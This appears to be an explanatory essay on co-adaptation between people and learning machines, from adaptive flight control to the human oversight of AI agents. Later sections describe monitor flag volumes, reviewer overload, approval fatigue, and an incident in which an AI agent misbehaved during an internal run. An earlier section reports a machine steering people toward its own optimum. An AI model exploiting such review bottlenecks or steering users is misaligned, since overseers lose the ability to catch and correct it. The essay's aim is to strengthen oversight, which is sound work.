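In a brain–computer interface, a program called a decoder translates neural activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The decoder adapts to the user, and the user's brain changes as it learns to work with the decoder. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* notes that models of these systems can become unstable if the two learning rates do not match. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden describe the general problem in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*. If a single learner improves step by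 step, any stable resting point is at least locally the best available, but there is no similar guarantee when several learners' results depend on one another's choices.

### Following a reference model

Engineers developed model reference adaptive control in the late 1950s for machines whose properties they do not know exactly. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a reference model, a set of equations for how the machine should respond to a command.
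2. While the machine operates, a computer feeds the operator's commands to the reference model as well as to the controller.
3. The computer subtracts the reference model's state from the machine's measured state. The difference is the system error.
4. The computer adjusts a set of weights. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the system error and to the signal that the weight multiplies.
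5. The controller adds a correction based on these weights to its ordinary fixed feedback, to cancel the unknown part of the machine's behaviour.

A machine with one state x shows why this works. Let c be the operator's command, u the adaptive correction, and w an unknown number that describes how the machine differs from its design:

dx/dt = −βx + c + wx + u.

The reference model leaves out the unknown part: dx_r/dt = −βx_r + c. The controller applies u = −ŵx, where ŵ is its current estimate of w, and updates the estimate by

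dŵ/dt = γxe,

where e = x − x_r is the system error and γ is the learning rate. Now define V = e² + (ŵ − w)²/γ. Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −2βe², so V never increases. The machine therefore stays within a fixed distance of its reference model, whatever the learning rate and whatever the command.

This proof does not limit the reference model's output. If a pilot's commands turn into a growing oscillation, the reference model will oscillate more and more, and the aircraft will follow it.

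### The stability limit with a delayed operator

In 2018, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, worked out when this can happen. They described the operator as a linear system with a fixed delay τ, who compares the machine's state with a target and issues commands. The whole loop is stable, and the system error goes to zero, if every root s of

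det(sI − A₀ − A_τ e^(−τs)) = 0

has a negative real part. Here I is the identity matrix, A₀ contains the effects that act at once, and A_τ contains those that act after the delay. Both matrices depend only on the operator's model and the reference model. The unknown properties of the machine do not appear in the condition, and neither does the learning rate.

With one target and one command, the calculation from the earlier sections applies with the reference model in place of the machine, so L(ω) is the operator's response multiplied by the reference model's. Suppose the reference model is a simple lag, 1/(Ts + 1), and the operator is a gain of 5 with a delay τ. The signal returns at its original size when ωT = √24, where the reference model lags by 78 degrees. The delay can add another 102 degrees before the total reaches 180, so the loop is stable if τ is less than about 0.36T. If the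 designer specifies an aircraft with T = 1 second, this pilot must react within about 0.36 seconds. A slower reference model would allow a longer delay.

Yucelen and colleagues also asked when the loop would be stable for any delay. In the single-command case, the operator's steady gain must be below 1, but that is not sufficient, because the returning signal must also be smaller than the original at every other frequency. Such an operator would track badly. The adaptive controller makes the machine settle at the commanded value, so with a gain below 1, proportional droop would leave the machine less than halfway to the target. Accurate tracking requires a higher gain, and stability then depends on the delay.

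The theorem assumes that the unknown part of the machine is a weighted sum of known functions, with only the weights unknown. The controls may be weaker than expected but must still act in the right direction. The theorem also assumes that the controller measures the machine's full state without delay and that the actuators have no limits. Leaving out actuator limits is a serious omission because the weights accumulate error as an integrator does, and they can keep changing while a control surface is already moving as fast as it can. The operator's gain, lead and delay are also constant, so the theorem does not cover a person who adapts along with the machine.

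The flight example is the pitch control of a Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet. The pilot model has a gain of 5, some lead, more smoothing, and a delay of 0.5 seconds. To obtain the reference model, Yucelen and colleagues designed a controller that balances tracking error against elevator movement, with a penalty μ on the movement. An earlier conference paper, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues' *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, gives the results for penalties from 0 to 50:

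| Pilot's delay | Low penalty μ | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.386 s | stable | stable | stable |
| 0.386 to 0.551 s | stable | unstable | stable |
| Above 0.551 s | unstable | unstable or stable | stable |

At a delay of 0.5 seconds, a designer who tested only the two ends of the range would miss the unstable region. Reducing the weight on accumulated error from 2.5 to below about 1.5 made the loop stable at this delay for every penalty tested. Similarly, lowering an integrator's gain helped Boeing cure an oscillation in the 777.

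Simulations of the complete loop, including the adaptation, matched the predictions. At μ = 10, the aircraft settled when the pilot's delay was 0.2 seconds and diverged when it was 0.5 seconds. With the longer delay, the loop was stable at a pilot gain of 4 but not at 5. Doubling the unknown part of the aircraft's dynamics did not affect stability, although it required more control effort from the elevator. In theory, then, a pilot can lose control of an aircraft whose adaptation is working perfectly, because the designer chose a reference model that a person with that delay and gain cannot control.

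Yousefi, Demir and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Linear Filter on Stability and Performance*, tried to restore stability with a filter between the pilot and the controller. Optimisation gave the filter (71s + 1)/(152s + 1), which stabilised a simulated 747 that had diverged without it. For anything faster than a very slow drift, this filter multiplies the pilot's command by 71/152, or 0.47. This is much like halving the sensitivity of the controls, which a practised pilot would probably compensate for but the simulated pilot could not.

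Yousefi and colleagues also show how imperfect adaptation affects the pilot. While the controller is still learning, its system error acts as a disturbance on the pilot's loop, and feedback multiplies this disturbance by S(ω), the same factor Stein used. Near the frequency where the pilot's loop has little margin, even a small, temporary system error can therefore cause a large tracking error.

### Models of a pilot who adapts

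*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2022) treats the pilot as an adaptive controller. The simulated pilot adjusts its gains until the aircraft follows a reference model, which is the closed loop that the crossover model predicts. The paper's theorem guarantees that this works for all delays up to some positive limit, but it does not give designers a convenient value for that limit.

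To test the model, 11 students used a joystick to follow a target whose motion combined seven sine waves. In the case reported in most detail, the machine changed suddenly from 4/(s + 1) to 6/(s + 0.5) at 70 seconds. A pilot model with fixed gains had matched the students before the change but became unstable after it. With this model, the crossover frequency rose from 4.5 to about 6.8 radians per second, so its product with the 0.3-second delay rose from 1.35 to 2.0, above the stability limit of π/2 (about 1.57). The students kept control, and their average crossover frequency fell from about 3.9 to 3.5 radians per second, which means they more than cancelled the increase in the machine's gain.

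The adaptive model also remained stable, and its output nearly always stayed between the highest and lowest of the students' outputs, but its fitted crossover frequency rose from 3.5 to 4.5 while the students' fell. The statistical test did not detect this difference. Tohidi and Yildiz averaged the signed difference between the model and each student over the run, which lets positive and negative errors cancel, and showed that the mean of these averages did not differ significantly from zero. The target also averages about zero, so a model that never moved might have passed. The experiment is good evidence that fixed pilot models fail after a sudden change, but much weaker evidence for the details of this adaptive model.

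The machine in that experiment changed once and did not adapt. In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, Habboush and Yildiz (2022) model an adaptive pilot and an adaptive controller in the same loop. The pilot knows how the machine normally behaves, but its properties seem to the pilot to keep changing as the controller learns. They prove that the errors stay bounded if the pilot's reaction delay is short enough, but again give no general figure for the limit. They note that adaptive controllers are still uncommon in piloted aircraft, partly because several flight tests showed unfavourable interactions with pilots.

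### A game between a person and a learning machine

In all these models, the pilot and the controller want the aircraft to do much the same thing. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the two have different goals. They recruited people online for three experiments, with 20 different people in each. A participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The machine chose a number m, which the participant could not see. The height of the bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on both numbers:

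c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125.

The machine's algorithm tried to reduce a different cost:

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm.

The person's best choice is h = m/3 − 2/15 for a fixed m, and the machine's best choice is m = h for a fixed h. These two rules are enough to work out most of the possible outcomes.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither side can gain by changing its own action alone. Both rules must hold at the equilibrium, so h = h/3 − 2/15, which gives h = m = −0.2.

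In a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person, the person chooses the best action after allowing for the machine's reply. Substituting that reply, m = h, makes the person's cost 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side correctly estimates how the other responds to it and acts as well as possible given that estimate.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium led by the machine, the machine commits to a rule for responding to the person. It chooses the rule so that the person's best action also minimises the machine's cost. Suppose the rule is m = Lh. The person's cost then contains the term (2/15 − 22L/75)h, which is zero when L = 5/11. With that value of L, the person's best action is h = 0, which makes m = 0 and puts the machine's cost at its minimum.

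| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, led by the person | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg (machine's optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the experiment on learning speed, the machine moved a fraction α of the way towards its best reply at each step. When α was 0, the machine stayed at its Nash action, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. When α was 1, the machine went straight to its best reply, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium, where their cost is 44 per cent lower. People had the same instructions and cost function throughout.

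The result shows something about how people explore. If the person and the machine had both followed their own slopes downhill at the same time, the machine's speed would not have changed where they came to rest. It matters if the person tries a small move and then waits to see whether the bar shrinks. Suppose the machine completes a fraction ρ of its reply before the person judges the move. The person then settles at

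h = (22ρ − 10)/(50 + 10ρ),

which is −0.2 for ρ = 0 and 0.2 for ρ = 1. A slow machine has hardly moved when the person judges the result, so the person learns only the direct effect of the action. With a fast one, the person also learns the effect of the machine's reply.

In another experiment, the machine made small shifts in its actions to estimate the rule people used to respond, then chose its own best rule in return. Over ten rounds, the rules moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, though the shift in the actions themselves was not statistically significant. Modelling the person left the machine worse off and the person better off.

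Trial and error worked better for the machine. In the remaining experiment, it started with the rule m = Lh at L = 1. In each round, it tried two slightly different values of L and moved L in the direction that lowered its own cost. After ten rounds, people's actions had moved close to the machine's optimum, although the machine never estimated their cost function. The final values of L still differed significantly from the predicted 5/11, but the machine's costs did not differ significantly from their minimum. Participants still chose nearly the best action available under each rule, so their sensible choices did not show that they benefited from the loop. They did worse than at the Stackelberg equilibrium, by 0.016 in theory, but better than at the Nash equilibrium.

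### Replication and limits

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the experiment on learning speed in versions where each side chose one or two numbers, with 30 people in each version. People again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine learned faster. Some of the researchers also worked on the original experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

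At an intermediate speed, α = 0.01, people settled about halfway between the two, and the machine's cost fell almost to its minimum. The formula above predicts the same effect in the original game, where ρ = 5/11 puts both actions at zero. A machine could therefore steer people to its own optimum by adjusting only its learning speed. If the machine updated once per recorded sample, it took about 1.7 seconds at α = 0.01 to complete two-thirds of its reply, so people seem to have judged their moves over a second or two.

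Isa and colleagues also showed one group the costs of nearby actions. This moved people towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them. The display showed what each action would cost if the machine's action stayed the same, but the machine was adapting too.

These participants all used a simple interface for less than half an hour, with a goal that someone else had set. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people in physical games also mostly reached Nash solutions, but that one person playing both sides with two hands reached cooperative ones. Someone who understands the machine's goal may likewise behave differently from someone who sees only a bar. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its strategy, though the machine could then reason a step further.

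### Choosing the speeds of learning

The simplest way to keep the person and the machine from continually readjusting to each other is to make one adapt much more slowly. If the machine is slower, the person can treat it as nearly fixed, and the earlier stability calculations apply at each moment. If the machine is much faster, the person experiences its adaptation as part of how it responds, which is the aim of an adaptive flight controller.

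A machine that adapts slowly fails when conditions change faster than it can learn, for instance after damage to an aircraft. One that adapts quickly fails when its actuators or sensors cannot keep up, and it does not help a person who cannot control the reference model. People also adapt at several speeds. A trained operator changes gain within a few seconds but may take weeks to acquire a skill, so software that updates daily changes more slowly than the operator's reactions but faster than their skill. When a company retrains one model on data from all its users, it can no longer set the retraining schedule from an individual's learning rate alone.

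If the person and the machine have different goals, making one adapt much faster than the other may give a stable loop but a poor result for the person. In the game above, people did worst when the machine adapted slowly. A designer therefore needs to calculate the result at each speed, as well as whether the loop settles.

Interfaces that read signals from the user's body give some evidence on how fast the machine should adapt. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, completely retraining a decoder every day, including the choice of neural signals it uses, disrupts the user's learning, but with occasional updates users develop skill much as they do with a fixed decoder. The University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department reports that Amy Orsborn, Samuel Burden and their team have published a game-theoretic framework for designing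 such interfaces in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Orsborn says that earlier designs were always ad hoc. Scientists still understand the brain's side of the adaptation poorly and find it hard to control, according to *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles*.

### Freezing one side, limiting updates and announcing changes

If the machine is fixed, only the person adapts. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove that, under their assumptions, adaptation by both user and decoder cannot outperform the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. But the designer has to find that decoder in advance, and it may stop being the best if the recorded signals drift. It is rarely possible to stop the person from adapting. The students in Tohidi and Yildiz's experiment adjusted to an unannounced change,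 and a person who could not adjust would have lost control.

A limit on the size of each update keeps the loop stable while the person catches up. Suppose a person has a gain margin of 1.5 and the machine raises its gain by 20 per cent, which leaves a margin of 1.25. Three such updates before the person responds would raise the gain by a factor of 1.73 and make the loop unstable. Van Ham's figure of two to five seconds for adapting to a sudden change suggests waiting longer than that between updates, at least for trained people in tracking tasks.

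Small updates can still add up to a large change, and the person may adjust to each one without noticing. If the adaptation then fails or resets, the person faces the whole change at once, as a pilot does when an autopilot that was masking a fault disconnects. The designer should therefore also limit the total change. Habboush and Yildiz do this by confining some of the controller's parameters to a preset range. However, a range narrow enough to protect the person may be too narrow for the controller to compensate for serious damage.

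Announcing a change lets the person prepare for it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* observes that people often have a wrong idea of what a robot can do and only partly adapt to it. In its model, the robot can decide when to take an action that reveals its capabilities. Announcing a change this way may help where a written notice would not, because a pilot who reads that the controls are now 30 per cent more sensitive still has to learn the new movements.

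Announcements work best for occasional, distinct changes. When a controller adapts continuously, there is no obvious moment to make one, and frequent notices would compete with the task for the person's attention. The display in Isa and colleagues' experiment also suggests that describing the machine's present state can mislead people if the machine is going to respond to their next action. In that case, they need to know how it will respond.

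## When the person supervises instead of steering

The crossover model is little help in understanding a person in supervisory control, who monitors automation and may not touch the controls for hours. The most important factor is where the person's attention is when something goes wrong. The delay before they respond also grows, from a few tenths of a second to anywhere between seconds and days.

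AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by choosing and taking actions themselves, cover much of this range. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, typically works for about 45 seconds before it returns to its user. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest one in a thousand of these turns lasted over 45 minutes. When monitoring software flags a transcript of an agent's work inside Anthropic, a person may not review it for several days.

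### How often to look

A supervisor with several things to watch can look closely at only one at a time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) worked out for NASA how often a person must look at each instrument on a panel. If a needle's fastest movement has a frequency of w cycles per second, the observer must look at least 2w times a second to reconstruct its motion. For example, if the fastest cycle takes ten seconds, the observer must look at least every five seconds. Someone who looks less often may see a slow movement that isn't there, just as flight recorders that sampled once a second showed fast oscillations at the wrong frequency.

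Each look takes longer if the needle has a wide range or the observer needs a precise reading. Let A be the typical size of the signal and E the acceptable error. The share of the observer's time that the instrument takes up is then

2w [K log₂(A/E) + C],

where K is the time needed to take in one bit of information and C is the time needed to move the eyes and fix them on the dial. These shares add up across the panel. Suppose K is 0.1 seconds, C is 0.3 seconds and A/E is 8, so that a look lasts 0.6 seconds. Each ten-second needle then takes 12 per cent of the observer's time. Eight of them take 96 per cent, and a ninth makes the job impossible.

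Even before the total reaches 100 per cent, two instruments may need attention at the same moment, and one has to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore proposed treating attention as a queue. They also noted that most real observers only check whether the signal is within limits, rather than reconstructing it. Such an observer should look again when the probability that the signal has crossed a limit exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much attention a look takes and how much harm a missed crossing would do. The observer should therefore look again sooner after a reading close to the limit.

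The experiments strongly supported the simple theory of how often and how long people look, but the queueing theory remained untested. Support for the 2w rule is weaker than it seems, because in earlier data on people watching four signals, the signals were equally strong and had equal tolerances. Someone who only checked whether signals were within limits would also have looked at each in proportion to its frequency.

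Looking also has a downside, which Sheridan (1970) took into account in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*. In this model, the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available, and chooses the interval between looks that gives the highest expected payoff. The method estimates the value of a look in advance by averaging over what it might reveal.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose a process drifts at random, so that the variance of its error grows by σ² an hour, and an error costs c times its square for each hour it lasts. A supervisor who resets the error to zero every T hours, at a cost of k per look, pays on average

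k/T + cσ²T/2

an hour. This is lowest when T = √(2k/(cσ²)). If a look costs £8 and cσ² is £4, the best interval is two hours and the total cost is £8 an hour. Looking every hour or every four hours costs £10. If looking becomes four times as expensive, the supervisor should look half as often.

Sheridan and Rouse later had people predict the output of a randomly disturbed system at their own pace. Participants tended to avoid long prediction intervals, even when the best strategy called for them.

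The time between a supervisor's checks is part of the loop's delay, because on average half that time passes before anyone can see a fault that begins at a random moment. Periodic checks work for processes that drift, but they don't protect against an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting a database. The supervisor has to approve such actions beforehand.

### Taking over

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* describes the central difficulty of taking over from an automated system. Naito (2026) summarizes it in *Flow-by-Flow*: automation leaves people with the work that suits them least, which is watching a system that usually works and intervening when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Improving the automation makes this work harder in one respect, because the person gets less practice and the remaining failures are the ones its designers did not foresee.

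The limits on manual control from earlier sections give a deadline for taking over. If the automation fails when the deviation is d, the deviation grows as e^(λt), and the largest recoverable deviation is D, then the person must have control within

ln(D/d)/λ.

If a machine has a divergence time constant of 2 seconds and D is ten times d, the person has 4.6 seconds to detect the deviation, understand the situation and act. Allen and colleagues gave detection times of up to 3 seconds for sudden changes in simple machines. A 3-second detection time would leave 1.6 seconds for the rest. Monitoring that catches the deviation at half the size would add only 1.4 seconds.

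Inexperienced people who are already steering can handle time constants of about 0.5 seconds, so they could easily control this machine if they had been steering it all along. They might still fail if they had to take over from its automation. A test of manual steering therefore cannot show that a person would be an adequate backup for the automation.

With slower processes, most of the delay may come after the person has noticed the problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which one of the company's agents misbehaved during an internal run. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay therefore came after the review had begun. A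 faster alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes, while authority to pause the run before investigating might have saved much more.

A supervisor who waits for a visible symptom also starts late. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Half the errors entered in roughly the first fifth of the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after another two-thirds of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often similar evidence would have led a supervisor to interrupt a healthy run.

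Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people also interrupt for other reasons, such as when the agent is slow or has already helped enough. The interruption rate also does not show how many turns needed an interruption and did not get one.

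### A queue in front of one reviewer

When people must approve work before it takes effect, the work forms a queue. Reviewer load is the review time needed for arriving work divided by the review time available. Suppose items arrive at random, a reviewer clears 6 an hour on average, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time from arrival to decision is then 1/(clearing rate − arrival rate).

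| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer load | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 0.92 | 2 hours | 11 |
| 8 | 1.33 | keeps growing | grows by 2 an hour |

Items wait even when the reviewer has spare time overall, because they arrive in bunches and the reviewer cannot use a quiet half-hour to review items that have not arrived yet. Going from 4 to 5.5 arrivals an hour adds less than 40 per cent to the work but makes the wait for a decision four times as long.

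Like a gain margin, the load shows how close the system is to instability. At 4 arrivals an hour, the work could grow by half before the queue became unstable, but at 5.5 it could grow by only 9 per cent. Recovery from an overload can be slow. After eight hours at 8 arrivals an hour, the backlog is 16 items, and if arrivals then fall to 4 an hour, the reviewer needs another eight hours to clear it.

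The waiting time also depends on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the standard formula for one server and random arrivals:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the load and c² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. In the example above c² is 1, so at 5.5 arrivals an hour an item waits 110 minutes and then spends 10 under review. If every review took exactly ten minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would fall to 55 minutes. Sending unusually long cases to a different reviewer can therefore considerably shorten the queue for the remaining items.

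### Reviewers who slow down under load

A real reviewer's speed changes with the workload. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, give the person a state x between 0 and 1 that reflects how busy they have recently been:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ.

The value of b is 1 while the person works and 0 while they rest, and τ is now the time over which past work affects them. The time needed for a task, S(x), depends on the state x when the task begins. In an earlier experiment, Savla and Frazzoli found that S(x) was U-shaped, so people were slow both when they had been idle and when they had been overworked.

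Suppose a reviewer takes S(x) = 8 + 32(x − 0.5)² minutes per item. A reviewer who has been busy half the time needs 8 minutes, and one who never stops needs 16. If τ is much longer than a single review, x is close to the fraction of time the reviewer has been working, so the reviewer clears x/S(x) items a minute. Working 71 per cent of the time clears about 4.5 items an hour, compared with 3.75 for working without rest, because the faster reviews more than make up for the breaks.

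This makes temporary surges dangerous. With 4 arrivals an hour, a rested reviewer in this example keeps up comfortably. But if a surge leaves a backlog so large that the reviewer works without a break, their capacity falls to 3.75 an hour, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. Working harder keeps the queue unstable because the reviewer needs rest to recover.

Savla and Frazzoli's remedy is a release policy in which a controller holds back each new task until the person's state falls below a fixed threshold (here about 0.71). They prove that this keeps the queue stable up to the highest arrival rate that any policy can sustain. The proof assumes identical tasks arriving at regular intervals and a controller that knows the person's state. Random arrivals would require more spare capacity, and the threshold would have to come from measurements of the reviewer.

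*Scheduling a Human Channel* (Bastopcu and Ulukus, 2018) gives a similar schedule for a fixed set of tasks and a limited total time. The person works without a break until they reach a maximum allowable utilisation, then alternates between work and rest. In this model the person should process every task, whereas *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) concludes that the person should drop some.

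The two models differ in how the value of a review grows with the time spent on it. Bastopcu and Ulukus assume that the first minutes are the most valuable, which favours giving every task some time. In the 2010 model, tasks lose value while they wait, and the value of a review follows an S-shaped curve, so a very short review achieves almost nothing. If a two-minute look at a complicated change catches few faults and a ten-minute review catches most of them, an hour spent on six changes is worth more than an hour spread over thirty. Reviewing AI-written code or legal text is probably closer to the S-shaped curve.

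### Faster drafting and longer waits

AI can reduce the average time a person spends on each task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an AI drafts the work almost instantly and a person spends r hours reviewing it. With probability p, the review misses an error that later requires rework. The average human time per task is therefore r plus p times the average rework time.

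In one example, a task takes about 1 hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of tasks return for rework, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. The occasional long repair raises c², the variance of task time divided by its squared mean, from 0.10 to 1.25. When one task arrives every two hours on average, AI increases the average wait before a person starts on a task from 33 to 42 minutes. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because a person working by hand is then close enough to overload that the saving in average time outweighs the added variation. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about 5 hours without AI and 3 with it.

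AI can therefore also stabilize a queue that would otherwise grow without limit. When 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the person in this example cannot keep up by hand, but can if at least 61 per cent of the tasks go through the AI. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even sending every task through the AI is not enough. However fast the AI drafts, it helps only if review and rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand.

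The same model shows why a busy reviewer checks less. The reviewer examines a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how effective each hour of review is, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts pass unread. In one example, the threshold rises from a risk of about 11 per cent to 33 per cent as risky drafts become more common. Bartolucci and Vivo present this as a rational response to scarce time, and they do not fit the model to data. Naito notes evidence of a similar effect in patent offices, where examiners who get less time per application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones.

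A reviewer's queue can look stable because the reviewer has stopped checking the work. In Savla and Frazzoli's model, a person under load slows down but keeps the same quality, so overload produces a backlog. A reviewer who instead keeps up by approving faster leaves no backlog, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue won't notice the problem.

### Capacity and growth

Naito writes the capacity condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the review time available. This means the reviewer's load, V × L / C, must be at most 1. When items arrive at random, the load needs to be well below 1, because the average wait grows without limit as the load approaches 1.

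Hiring more reviewers postpones an overload but does not prevent it if the work keeps growing by a constant percentage. If load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the review capacity buys

ln 2/ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

If the review load grows by 30 per cent a year, permanently cutting it by 95 per cent delays overload by 11.4 years, while halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, but describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Growth of 30 per cent a year will not continue for ever, but it is realistic for a few years in places where anyone can submit AI-assisted work. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month.

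The gap between volume and capacity is far wider for companies that monitor their own AI agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering and AI-written summaries. Reviewers can keep up only because software first removes all but about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human review. At 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. They acknowledge that a company could assign more people in an emergency. Many of the flags would probably also have the same cause, so reviewers might need to read only a few before deciding to stop the agents responsible. Still, the example shows that a review team sized for normal weeks cannot handle an incident one flag at a time. In *Risks and controls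 for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also advise planning for cases where oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### What approval rates and seeded errors show

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before each potentially risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Many also found ways to avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the checks altogether.

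A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the requests were probably harmless. A reviewer who rejected exactly the dangerous ones might also approve 97 per cent. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

An evaluator can test a reviewer by deliberately inserting errors, making sure they can do no harm, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

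The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But the test commands were obvious and the sample was large, so ordinary users seem unlikely to catch most of the dangerous commands they see. The decline over a session suggests that each request makes the next one less useful.

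Seeded errors also give an estimate of how many real faults get through. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded faults and finds 9 real ones in the same work. The catch rate is 60 per cent, so about 15 real faults were present and 6 escaped. With only 20 seeds, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent, which means between about 3 and 14 real faults escaped. The estimate also assumes that the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones, but testers may not know which kinds of fault they should worry about when they choose what to seed.

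Other fields use such tests routinely. The US Transportation Security Administration projects false images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues recommend the same for companies that monitor their own AI agents, and report that no company has published such a test of the people who review flagged activity. They add that the tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. If a company recorded the catch rate along with the queue length and the time since the reviewer's last break, it could also find the workload at which its reviewers stop being useful.

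### Spending attention where it can still help

Reviewers who can't read everything should concentrate on actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, an example being an email sent to a customer. If a group of agents takes 600 actions an hour and the same share applies, about 5 an hour would need approval in advance. The reviewer from the earlier example, who clears 6 an hour, would have a load of 0.8, and each action would wait 50 minutes on average for a decision. People could check a sample of the remaining actions afterwards.

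An AI model made those classifications from individual actions, without seeing the rest of the agent's work, and several harmless-looking actions can together have an irreversible effect. Even when an action can be undone, undoing it may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again.

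Many actions are reversible only for a time. A company can withdraw a wrong price until someone buys at it, and a faulty software update until other programs depend on it. The review has to finish before that time runs out, so a good rule is to review the item with the least time left first, skipping any that it is too late to help. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the items that software has marked as safe, since otherwise nobody would find out if the classification was wrong.

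A limit on unfinished work keeps the delay bounded. If the agents must pause whenever six items are waiting or under review, the last item admitted takes about an hour on average, however fast the agents can work. But pausing leaves the agents idle. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that its agents already spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Such waiting gives companies a strong reason to remove the people instead of slowing the agents.

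### Can AI do the reviewing?

The strongest evidence in favour comes from Anthropic's experiment with the seeded commands. An AI classifier judged the same 1,053 commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic has since made this automatic check the default for many users. A full comparison would also need to count the safe commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked, because people are more likely to switch off a classifier that stops too much work.

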